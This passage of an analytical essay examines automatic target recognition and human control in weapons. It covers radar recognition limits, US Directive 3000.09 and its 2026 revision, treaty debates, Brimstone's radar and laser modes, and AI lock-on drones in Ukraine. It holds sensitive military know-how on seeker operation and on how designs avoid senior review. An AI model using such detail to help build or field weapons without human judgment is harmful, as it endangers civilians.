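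He traced the poor performance largely to clutter and the variability of targets. Software could give useful results in low to medium clutter, but nobody had a reliable way to measure clutter, so "medium" was a matter of opinion. What counted as clutter also depended on the target, since a bush that no algorithm would mistake for a tank might pass for a crouching soldier. Without a good measure, an army could not predict whether software that had worked elsewhere would work on a new battlefield.

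Targets also varied in appearance, and an enemy could add to the variation with camouflage and decoys. A ROC curve held only for one processor, one scene and one set of training and test images, a limitation Ratches called the "bane" of the technology. Changing the processor, scene or images could change which objects the software marked.

The Air Force panel had recommended simulation for the first evaluation of new algorithms. But when Ratches and his colleagues compared simulated and real images, detection rates were similar but false alarm rates were very different. Ratches suspected that the artificial backgrounds did not contain the same confusing objects as real ones.

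Secrecy slowed progress further. The military held the realistic images, and university researchers often could not access them, so some developed their algorithms using images of civilian vehicles on American highways.

Ratches thought that false alarms, besides making operators switch the aid off, could be dangerous in ground combat. Firing at a false target reveals the crew's position and invites return fire. A tank that fired automatically at whatever its software classified as a target could therefore endanger its own crew as well as bystanders.

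Because of these difficulties, he suggested that aided recognition might be the best armies could hope for. He wrote that full automation "may be unattainable" or would at best take a long time to mature. Aided recognition would mature sooner because people could make the harder judgments while the software shortened the search.

Ratches gave an expert's opinion more than a demonstration, and he admitted that he could not properly support his claims about the technology's reliability without citing classified work. He and the Air Force panel were concerned with different sensors and different kinds of combat, but they agreed about the main obstacle.

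Dougherty and Ratches disagreed more about where improvement would come from. Dougherty saw promise in sharper radar images, three-dimensional laser scanners and combinations of sensors, because an object that causes a false alarm on one sensor may not do so on another. Ratches thought imaging sensors were already close to their physical limits and that gains would have to come from better algorithms or better ways of presenting results to operators. He also pointed out that laser scanners were of little use for searching.

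Algorithms have improved greatly since then, but they are still weak at rejecting unfamiliar objects. Neural networks now score about 99% on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained networks to name ten kinds of target and reject other vehicles. Their best combinations of networks named about 92% of the targets correctly when no rejection was required, but overall accuracy was only 74% to 76% when they also had to reject other vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied gaps in a library of training images. When the nearest training images of a vehicle came from an angle 45 degrees away, and the library covered most other vehicles at the test angle, the network mistook the vehicle for one of those others in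 89.5% of its images. This isn't directly comparable with the 90% figure from 2005, because the network could not answer "unknown" and had seen the same vehicles from another angle. Outside radar, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports that stronger image features made classifiers more accurate on familiar objects but did not stop them from confidently accepting unfamiliar ones that looked similar. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, still list recognizing unfamiliar targets as a task for future research.

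## What the law and US Directive 3000.09 require of the operator

Under the law of armed conflict, a gunner who accepts a box on the screen and fires is carrying out an attack, and whoever planned or decided on that attack has legal duties. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists these duties most fully. Software can help people meet them, but each duty depends on something that a label such as "tank, 0.8" leaves out.

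| Duty | Articles | What the software can add | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | 48, 51, 52 | Finds objects and names their class | Whose they are and how people are using them |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | One piece of evidence | Whether that evidence is enough |
| Hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | A count of people and vehicles nearby | What the attack is worth |
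| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm would be excessive | 57(2)(b) | Notices some changes in the scene | Whether a change matters |

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not parties either. Customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they regard them as binding, still obliges these countries not to target civilians and to avoid causing them excessive harm. The United States accepts both rules but disputes some of the protocol's details.

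One of those disputes was over how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one, and Article 52 has a similar rule for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use. The Pentagon long denied that customary law required this. In 2023 it revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Neither text sets a numerical threshold for doubt, so an engineer cannot derive the right operating point for a recognition system from the law.

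The word "feasible" also leaves room for judgment. States generally take it to mean whatever is practicable in the circumstances, so a gunner under fire is allowed a quicker check than a staff officer with plenty of time.

### What an image cannot show

A classifier can learn to recognize a T-72 because the people who labelled its training images knew which vehicles were T-72s. But US rules of engagement define "hostile intent" as the threat of an imminent use of force, which depends on what somebody is about to do. Two men crouching beside a road at night with a long tool may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe. If their thermal images are the same in both cases, training software on more such images will not enable it to distinguish them.

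The legal status of a person or object is hard to determine from appearance. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders gains protection under Article 41 while still wearing the same uniform. A house can become a military objective if somebody uses it as a command post. Tanks are easier to classify because they are military by nature, but the label "tank" does not show which side the tank belongs to.

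Software could collect indirect evidence, for example by tracking a man for an hour and recording that he came from a known weapons store. People also infer intent from behaviour, and they often get it wrong. An operator improves on the software mainly by having information the software lacks, such as where friendly units are, what came over the radio ten minutes ago or when local farmers irrigate their fields. An operator who has only the same image and a few seconds to look at it can't see intent either.

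### The wording of the directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the original version as the first policy any country announced on fully autonomous weapons. The directive covers only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

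The central rule of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), kept in its 2023 replacement of the same title, is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Neither version defines "appropriate levels", and both Arms Control Today and Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticise this omission.

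Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon's design to allow human judgment over "the use of force". That judgment can be a commander's, and it need not cover each target. A captain who switches on a ship's defensive gun because missiles are approaching has exercised that judgment, although nobody will approve the individual shots. The US government told UN negotiators in 2018 that the wording was deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even between functions of the same weapon.

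Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 text said "human operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so dropping "human" did not change the meaning. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

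Both versions list functions that software may perform in a semi-autonomous system:

- acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets
- cueing them to the operator
- prioritising selected targets
- timing the shot
- steering the weapon onto a selected target

Almost everything in the Longbow and Comanche designs is on this list, which applies only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select the target.

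The meaning of "select" therefore matters a great deal. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, asked whether it meant "detect" or "select". The 2012 glossary was fairly clear, because it defined target selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged, and software that names a vehicle does not determine that. In 2023 the definition became the *identification* of a target for engagement, which is closer to what recognition software does. The older wording was better because it left less room to argue that software selects targets when it proposes a list of them. That argument would probably fail even now, because the 2023 glossary still places identifying and cueing potential targets under semi-autonomous systems.

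The 2023 version clarifies what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not, so an operator who tells a missile to hit any T-72 it finds has not selected a target in the directive's sense. This matters for missiles that can search an area for vehicles, such as Britain's Brimstone.

The operator can select a group of targets, however, so a weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if nobody has looked at the particular vehicle it hits. The directive also counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the user's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The table applies the 2023 definitions to some of the weapons described earlier and to two simpler cases. The classifications are inferences from the directive's text, and several of the weapons are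 older than the directive.

| Weapon | Likely category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Sight that cues a gunner, who fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Longbow missile fired at a chosen vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
| BAT sent against one particular tank column | Semi-autonomous, if procedures keep other vehicles out of its search area | No |
| LOCAAS looking for anything that matches its stored shapes | Autonomous | Yes |
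| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous | No |
| Gun with a cueing mode and a mode that fires without an operator's choice | Both | Yes |

The situation in the last row is common. According to the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, the US definitions are imprecise because many existing weapons fit more than one of them, depending on their mode. The 2023 directive deals with this by requiring the review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless that mode is exempt.

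### How keeping the operator avoids the review

The senior review is the directive's main check on autonomous weapons. Three top officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the forces field it. In the 2023 version, the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

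The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will operate within the time and area its commander intended, and that its way of choosing targets accounts for risks to non-targets. Before fielding, they also need realistic test results and a completed legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use can require an approved weapon to go through the whole review again. These requirements are hard to meet for software whose error rate changes with the terrain.

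A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode does not need these approvals. Suppose two companies offer the Army gun sights with the same camera and recognition software. With the first sight, the software marks a vehicle, and the gun fires only after the gunner selects it. With the second, the gun fires by itself once the software's score passes a threshold. Only the second sight needs the signatures of senior officials, six in all, so a program manager with a deadline has a good reason to leave the choice to the gunner even if the software is excellent.

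Breaking Defense's reporting suggests that the review process itself used to be a deterrent. An interviewee told the outlet that it had not been clear whom to approach or how to start a review, and that the 2023 revision established the procedure. It is hard to know how often the review has decided a design. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

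An aided system is still subject to the judgment rule and to the requirements for realistic testing, operator training and a legal review. The department is also supposed to document why the weapon is exempt. But the rules barely address the quality of the operator's choice. The interface has to be understandable, give feedback on the *system's* status and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off. The rules don't specify how well the operator must be able to see the target, how long the operator should have, or whether there must be any evidence apart from the software's label. A gunner who accepts every box within half a second could satisfy the definition of a semi-autonomous system as well as one who checks each box carefully.

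Software that only produces a list of targets may escape the directive altogether, because the 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

### The 2019 reports and what the text allows

In 2019, Directive 3000.09 did not require a human to make every lethal decision, though press reports claimed it did when the Army asked industry for help with ATLAS, a project to automate parts of tank gunnery. The version then in force, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) with changes made in May 2017, had the same clause about appropriate levels of judgment.

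The directive defines weapons that engage targets without further human input and sets out how to get them approved, so it does not require a human to decide every engagement. It also exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review, chiefly supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks on staffed bases and crewed ships and vehicles. The 2012 version barred these defences from selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to materiel (equipment such as incoming missiles). Neither version bans autonomous weapons that attack people. Such weapons need approval, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

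Gubrud opposed autonomous weapons. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), written within a week of the policy's release, he correctly saw in it a presumption that the United States would develop and use them.

The press error is understandable because the claim is nearly true of semi-autonomous weapons, where an operator has to select the target or group, and because it resembles what officials say about current practice. A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from 2026, said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The department could change that practice without breaking the directive.

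The 2023 revision added the definition of a target group and extended the exemption for defensive systems to those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also dropped the 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft or vehicle could not start choosing its own targets if its link to the operator failed. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets in that situation would now presumably count as having an autonomous mode and need the senior review. The waiver clause no longer excludes the legal review, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

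In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls the 2023 revision the policy's first major update. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, called the changes "relatively minor" and said the department's ten-year deadline for reissuing directives had prompted them. The changes are minor, as Horowitz says, for a gunner with a cueing sight.

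### The directive under revision in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for annual reviews after that. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" but does not mention confirmation by an operator. No new version appears to have been published by early October, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

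The order followed a public dispute. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk, Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot, and Anthropic sued. Both sides' demands are consistent with the directive, which does not ban fully autonomous weapons. If it did, Anthropic would have had much less reason to ask for the assurance.

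The Pentagon had also changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to the Bloomberg report, a new chapter describes an expected future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person who monitors can stop an attack but does not have to approve it first, so such a weapon would be autonomous under the directive. The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

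Congress may write parts of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would make the senior review a legal requirement and specify what human judgment involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an engagement, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. Even this stricter text would not require anyone to confirm each target. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Congress had not settled the final bill by early October.

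Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. If the new version made the senior review quicker or narrower, programs would have less incentive to keep an operator. Demand for autonomous weapons is already growing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth ordered preparations on 30 September for a new autonomous warfare command, and that the Army followed a day later with plans to field "autonomous fires" faster.

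### Whether the law itself requires confirmation

A directive is only policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. If international law already required a human to confirm each target, the rewriting would matter much less. The argument that it does goes roughly like this:

1. The people who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and call the attack off if the facts change.
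2. These duties fall on people, who cannot hand them over to a machine.
3. Nobody can fulfil them by approving a type of target in advance, because the software's label leaves open who is in the vehicle and who is standing next to it, and the answers can change before the weapon strikes.
4. So a person has to judge each target shortly before the weapon strikes it.

Few governments dispute the duty to verify. The United States also agrees that the duties fall on people, and it uses this point in its law of war manual to defend autonomous weapons. On the US view, the law binds the commander and the operator but does not prescribe a weapon's design. An autonomous weapon, like a rifle, doesn't have to tell a soldier from a civilian, as long as the person who uses it can use it lawfully in the circumstances.

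The main disagreement is over whether an operator may approve engagements in advance, and the argument that a human must confirm each one is too broad. When a warship is far from any shipping lane, its captain can treat anything approaching at three times the speed of sound as a missile, and knows this before switching on the guns. Waiting for someone to confirm each missile would protect no civilians and might lose the ship. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, notes that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon includes mundane systems that have existed for decades. If the law required confirmation of every engagement, many navies would have been breaking it all that time.

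The argument is much stronger for a weapon that searches for vehicles to attack on a road with civilian traffic. The commander cannot know in advance which vehicles will pass, and the software may label a civilian truck as a missile launcher. Approving "missile launchers" as a class does not verify that the truck is one. Someone has to look at each target or make sure that only enemy vehicles can be there.

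When the commander must carry out these duties depends on what counts as one "attack". If launching a weapon that will search for an hour is a single attack, the commander may be able to verify everything before launch, but if each strike during that hour is a separate attack, the duties apply again to each one. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which does not settle the question. The longer the weapon searches and the wider the area, the less convincing it is to treat all its strikes as one decision.

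Better software would weaken the argument in some places. The 2005 Air Force panel attributed the constraints under the rules of engagement largely to software errors, which may become less common. If a future system made fewer mistakes than a tired gunner, the duty to take feasible precautions might count against relying on the gunner alone. But however much image classification improved, a commander would still have to judge the military value of an attack.

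Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has asked states for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, they would limit the kinds of target, the duration and area of use, and use where civilians are present, and would require human supervision and the ability to step in. They would not require confirmation everywhere, though people often think the ICRC is asking for that. A weapon could attack tanks without confirmation in a place with no civilians, but a human would have to choose the target if the weapon were aimed at people.

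The ICRC bases its proposals on ethics as well as law. It argues that existing rules already limit autonomous weapons, but its call for new ones suggests that the existing rules do not clearly settle the matter. Human Rights Watch and the UN Secretary-General also support a treaty. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, 2021) lists the United States, Britain, Australia, Israel and Russia among the powers that, as of 2019, opposed new international regulation on the grounds that existing law was enough.

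Supporters of a treaty reply that commanders cannot meet their duties with a weapon whose targets they cannot foresee. The United States answers that using such a weapon without meeting those duties is already unlawful. That is sound as law, but it leaves each government to judge its own weapons, often in secret and by a standard as vague as "appropriate". The treaty supporters' standard, "meaningful human control", is also vague. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate and proposes "mindful" instead, but that seems no easier to test.

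The UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument, which need not be a treaty. The group works by consensus, so any state can block the result. Its draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase compatible with both the American view and the ICRC's. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. As of early October 2026, states had not agreed on a treaty, and the convention's members were due to consider the group's work at a review conference in November.

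## Brimstone and lock-on drones: weapons that need an operator's choice

The Royal Air Force (RAF) bought Brimstone, an anti-tank missile for fast jets, to find armoured vehicles by itself inside an area the crew had set. It entered service in March 2005, and by August 2007 Britain had ordered a laser seeker for it so that a person could point out each target. The missile kept its radar and Britain's treaty obligations did not change, so Brimstone is a good test of whether technology, law or the setting in which a weapon is used keeps an operator choosing the targets.

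Think Defence, a British website on military equipment, traces the requirement for Brimstone to 1981. The RAF expected to be heavily outnumbered by Warsaw Pact armour and could not sustain the loss of crews to the air defences around it. When the Ministry of Defence reissued the requirement in 1992, it asked for a completely autonomous weapon. It chose Brimstone in 1996, largely because a crew could fire it from a safe distance and return.

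### How the radar seeker picks a vehicle

The Apache Longbow's radar-guided Hellfire searches around one object the crew has picked. Brimstone resembles Hellfire in size and shape, but it can also search an area where nobody has picked out a vehicle. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this the missile's indirect mode, used for targets the crew cannot see. In the direct mode, the pilot selects a target through the aircraft's sight.

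An RAF squadron's weapons leader, Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, listed what the missile needs to know before launch:

- the target's latitude, longitude and altitude
- the distance at which to start searching
- the distance at which to stop
- the distance at which to destroy itself if it has found nothing
- the attack mode

By delaying the start of the search, the crew can send the missile over friendly troops without the seeker considering their vehicles.

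According to a NATO lecture, *The Who, What, Where and When of Radar Targeting*, the missile descends to about 300 metres after launch and uses its radar to follow the ground. In the search area, the beam sweeps from side to side as the missile flies forward. The radar works at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about three millimetres, which lets a small antenna pick out fairly fine detail. The lecture gives an estimated range of about two kilometres for detecting a tank.

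The processor compares each promising echo with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. It can use the object's size, the pattern of strong reflections along it and how its surfaces change the polarisation of the radar waves. Think Defence reports that the seeker could distinguish a main battle tank from a truck. The missile rejects poor matches and keeps searching, and it steers towards an echo that matches closely enough. The ministry has not published how close the match has to be.

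In a point attack, all the missiles search the same area, while in an area attack each searches its own. Against a column of vehicles, each missile targets a different position in the line, so one might attack the first valid target it detects and another the third. Army Technology reports that this numbering, together with other engagement rules in the software, reduces the chance of two missiles hitting the same tank. Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements, so in 2006 a crew had no way to send a missile new instructions after launch.

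How well the crew can choose depends on how recent its information is. If a scout reported a tank column ten minutes before the missile arrives, and the column can drive at 20 kilometres an hour, the tanks may be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. The crew can search the whole circle, including any other vehicles driving there, or search a smaller area and risk finding nothing.

Mulholland reported 21 hits from 22 missiles fired in the RAF's 2005 trials. Think Defence gives 30 hits from 31 missiles for tests in California that October. Either way the rate is about 96%, but it is little evidence of how well the missile selects targets autonomously. In the California tests the aircrew designated the targets, by eye or with a targeting pod, and neither account mentions civilian vehicles on the range.

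### Why the RAF wanted a laser seeker

The official explanations were vague. FlightGlobal (2008) quoted the head of the RAF, Sir Glenn Torpy, as saying the change would give more capability against "the targets we're up against at the moment". The ministry told the magazine only that it wanted to make existing weapons more suitable for their environment. A 2010 parliamentary answer, which Think Defence reproduces, gives the cost of developing the new version (about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original) but not the reason for developing it.

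In 2011 the trade publication FlightGlobal reported that Brimstone's radar-only seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement in the conflicts of the time. Defense Media Network wrote that the rules required a person to watch the engagement until impact. *Brimstone* (2018), published by the manufacturer MBDA, also links the operator's role to restrictive rules of engagement. These accounts agree, but Britain keeps the rules confidential, so nobody outside the government can check the accounts against them.

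To illustrate the problem, Defense Media Network claims that a school bus and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same to the radar. This probably misdescribes the original missile, because a seeker built to accept tanks and reject trucks should have rejected both vehicles. Its more immediate defect in Afghanistan was that it would have rejected most of what the RAF wanted to hit. Engineers could have loosened the match to accept pickups, but then there would have been a real danger of hitting the school bus, or at least any farmer's pickup.

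The laser also let the RAF attack targets that the radar could hardly detect. The manufacturer's current data sheet, MBDA's *2023 Brimstone datasheet* (2025), recommends laser guidance alone for stationary targets with little or no radar reflection. After the new version's first operational flight, in December 2008, a crew member said it could attack any likely target, including people and buildings. The second seeker therefore met this need as well as the one created by the rules of engagement.

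With the laser-guided version of Brimstone, a crew member finds the object on the targeting pod's screen, or a controller on the ground describes it over the radio. The crew member has to decide what it is, whose it is and who is near it, then hold a laser spot on it so the missile can home in on the reflected light. In the original version, the seeker selected a target from the vehicles in the search area.

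With laser guidance alone, the crew can move the laser spot onto empty ground if a child runs into the street. Supacat's *HMT Common Base Platform with mission module Brimstone* (2024), a brochure for a truck-mounted launcher, describes a dual mode in which the laser marks the exact target before the missile's radar takes over. This helps against a fast vehicle, which is hard to keep a laser spot on. But once the radar has taken over, moving the spot may no longer redirect the missile, so a person could watch until impact and still be unable to prevent it.

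The operator had not been left out of Brimstone for technical reasons. Think Defence reports that the manufacturer suggested a laser-guided version in 2000, but the Ministry of Defence did not take up the idea. The ministry paid for one only when the RAF was fighting opponents without tank columns.

### Libya, September 2011

The RAF first used Brimstone's radar-only mode in combat in Libya, although some accounts describe this as a return to that mode. Times Aerospace's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* reports that two Tornados fired 24 of the original missiles near Sebha on 15 September. The ministry's announcement, *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya* (2011), describes the salvo as the first of its kind in action. Earlier in Libya and in Afghanistan, crews had fired Brimstones one at a time with laser guidance.

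The ministry's stated reason was that NATO had found a large concentration of the former regime's armoured vehicles. People had already established roughly where the vehicles were and whose side they were on, which the seeker could not work out. Brimstone then had only to pick out armour and spread the missiles among several vehicles, which it was built to do. The ministry did not explain how it had ruled out civilian vehicles nearby.

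Observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire, about a third of the number of missiles. This is far below the rate in trials, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a vehicle can be wrecked without burning, and two missiles may have struck the same one. The ministry thought the salvo had probably destroyed or badly damaged other vehicles. It published no count of missiles that found nothing or hit the wrong object.

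Ten weeks earlier, a Libyan government T-55 tank had sheltered from air attack in an alleyway. According to Think Defence, a single dual-mode Brimstone destroyed it without damaging the surrounding buildings. The radar seeker was built for targets like the T-55, but with houses on both sides, the RAF used the version that let a person designate the target.

Both attacks took place in the same war, under the same treaties, so a legal ban on radar-only attacks cannot explain the difference. The rules of engagement may have distinguished between the desert and the alley, but if so, that distinction was based on the setting. The RAF also did not need a better seeker at Sebha than it had owned in 2005. The setting decided which mode was acceptable because the radar could not recognise a lawful target. "Armoured vehicle" was a good stand-in for "lawful target" among a known concentration of enemy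 armour, but no category the radar could measure would have served as well among the pickups of Helmand.

British doctrine had set nearly the same limit six months before the salvo. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 2/11* (2011), a note on unmanned aircraft, judged some autonomous operation "probably achievable now" against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered places, and cited data from Brimstone. The ministry expected this to help little in cluttered cities. It also wrote that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors if it could be shown to assess distinction and proportionality properly, though it thought both would be very hard for a machine. Brimstone does not assess proportionality, so at Sebha the people who chose the area had to make that judgment.

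In *Killer Robots*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Boillot (2013) objected that the doctrine gave no guidance on how to set such limits. She wrote that the case for lawful use of existing automatic weapons depends on the operator understanding the sensor and controlling where and for how long it works. Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack, but accepted that one attack might include several target objects. The Sebha salvo could meet that standard if the planners knew enough about the area, but the public record has too little detail to show whether they did.

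### What a drone pilot decides at lock-on

Experts believe that Britain has supplied the original Brimstone to Ukraine. In The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, Justin Bronk, an air power researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, called it the nearest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in that war. By contrast, a pilot picks the individual target for most of the small attack drones that both sides use in far greater numbers, and software may fly the last stretch.

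The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by watching live video from its camera. Jamming can cut the radio link as the drone nears its target, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Without further guidance, the drone then usually misses. Lock-on software lets the pilot mark an object on the video before the link is lost. The drone stores an image of the object and follows it, even if it moves, as the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* explains. The software finds the best match in each new frame, measures how far it is from the centre of the picture and steers the drone to reduce that distance.

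A tracker of this kind does not have to identify what it is following, because the pilot has already done so. It can follow a tank, a burnt-out hull or a tractor equally well. This is terminal guidance, which the US Air Force's reviewers already considered feasible in 2005. Under the US definition, a drone that works this way would count as semi-autonomous.

At lock-on the pilot has decided that an object is worth attacking, based on the evidence available at that moment. The quality of that evidence depends heavily on distance. In an image 1,280 pixels wide from a camera with a 90-degree view, a tank 2.4 metres high is about three pixels tall at 500 metres, or one and a half line pairs. By Johnson's criteria that is enough to detect the tank but not to recognise it. At 100 metres the tank is about 15 pixels tall, almost enough to identify it. If jamming starts further from the target, the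 pilot has to lock on sooner, with less evidence.

Pilots often have other help. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical strike mission includes someone who watches sensor and electronic warfare feeds. A surveillance drone overhead may also have followed the vehicle for some time. The pilot may then need the FPV camera only to see which object the rest of the team meant.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026), from a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, describes the software as operating in the last several hundred metres. A drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, the target vehicle may pass behind trees and the tracker may settle on something else, or an ambulance may pull up beside the target vehicle. The pilot can see this and turn the drone away unless jamming has cut the link, in which case nobody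 can call off the attack.

The software can also lock onto people. The 20 seconds matter more for them because a soldier may surrender in that time, and a tracker that follows his outline will keep following it after he does.

### Hit rates and scale

The best-known figure comes from a March 2025 CSIS study, which found, according to Breaking Defense (2025), that AI models on Ukrainian drones had raised the odds of hitting a target three- or four-fold. The software could produce such a gain without being better than a pilot at recognising targets. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 70 of 100 drones, all of which miss, and pilots hit with half of the other 30, making 15 hits. If the software completes the approach for 56 of the 70 and hits with half of those, it adds 28 hits, bringing the total to 43, nearly three times as many.

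These numbers are invented, but they show why the gain depends on the jamming. A hit rate doesn't measure whether the pilot identified the target correctly. If a pilot mistakes a parked tractor for a gun and the drone strikes it, the strike still counts as a hit.

Soldiers disagree about how well the systems work. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said it would have been impossible without the extra guidance. Bohdan, a Ukrainian operator whose unit had tried AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled vehicles on uneven ground badly. These are anecdotes about products that developers keep changing, so both may be right.

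In the same article Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian technology executive, argued that Russia had found a better answer by connecting drones to their pilots with optical fibre. Jamming cannot interrupt the cable, so the pilot still sees the target and can turn the drone away in the last seconds. This works where the cable's length and risk of snagging are acceptable.

According to Trench Art, a military newsletter, large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. There is no reliable count of FPV drones with lock-on. The Australian Army Research Centre says Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025, but that figure includes drones without lock-on.

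An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. These claims come from a single source, and "targeting" could mean anything from following a marked object to choosing which object to strike.

### Drones that look for their own targets

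In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. It is less clear whether that is still true in 2026. Janes describes the Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres, as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, but this does not establish how often crews let it attack something that nobody had marked.

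Ukraine's defence ministry has described a similar sequence for long-range drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). The drone navigates without satellite signals by comparing the ground with stored imagery. Near the target, it switches from manual to autonomous control, and software identifies military equipment in the live video. If a planner has chosen a particular radar at known coordinates, the software only has to find that radar. If the planner has chosen an airfield and the software takes whichever aircraft it recognises first, the drone works like Brimstone in its indirect mode, but with a camera instead of radar.

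| Weapon | What a person chooses | Evidence for the choice | What is left to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone, radar only | A search area and an attack mode | Surveillance, possibly some minutes old | Picking vehicles in the area and steering |
| Brimstone, laser | One object | Live picture from the aircraft or a controller's report | Steering to the laser spot |
| FPV drone with lock-on | One object | Live video, sometimes other drones' feeds | Following the object and steering |
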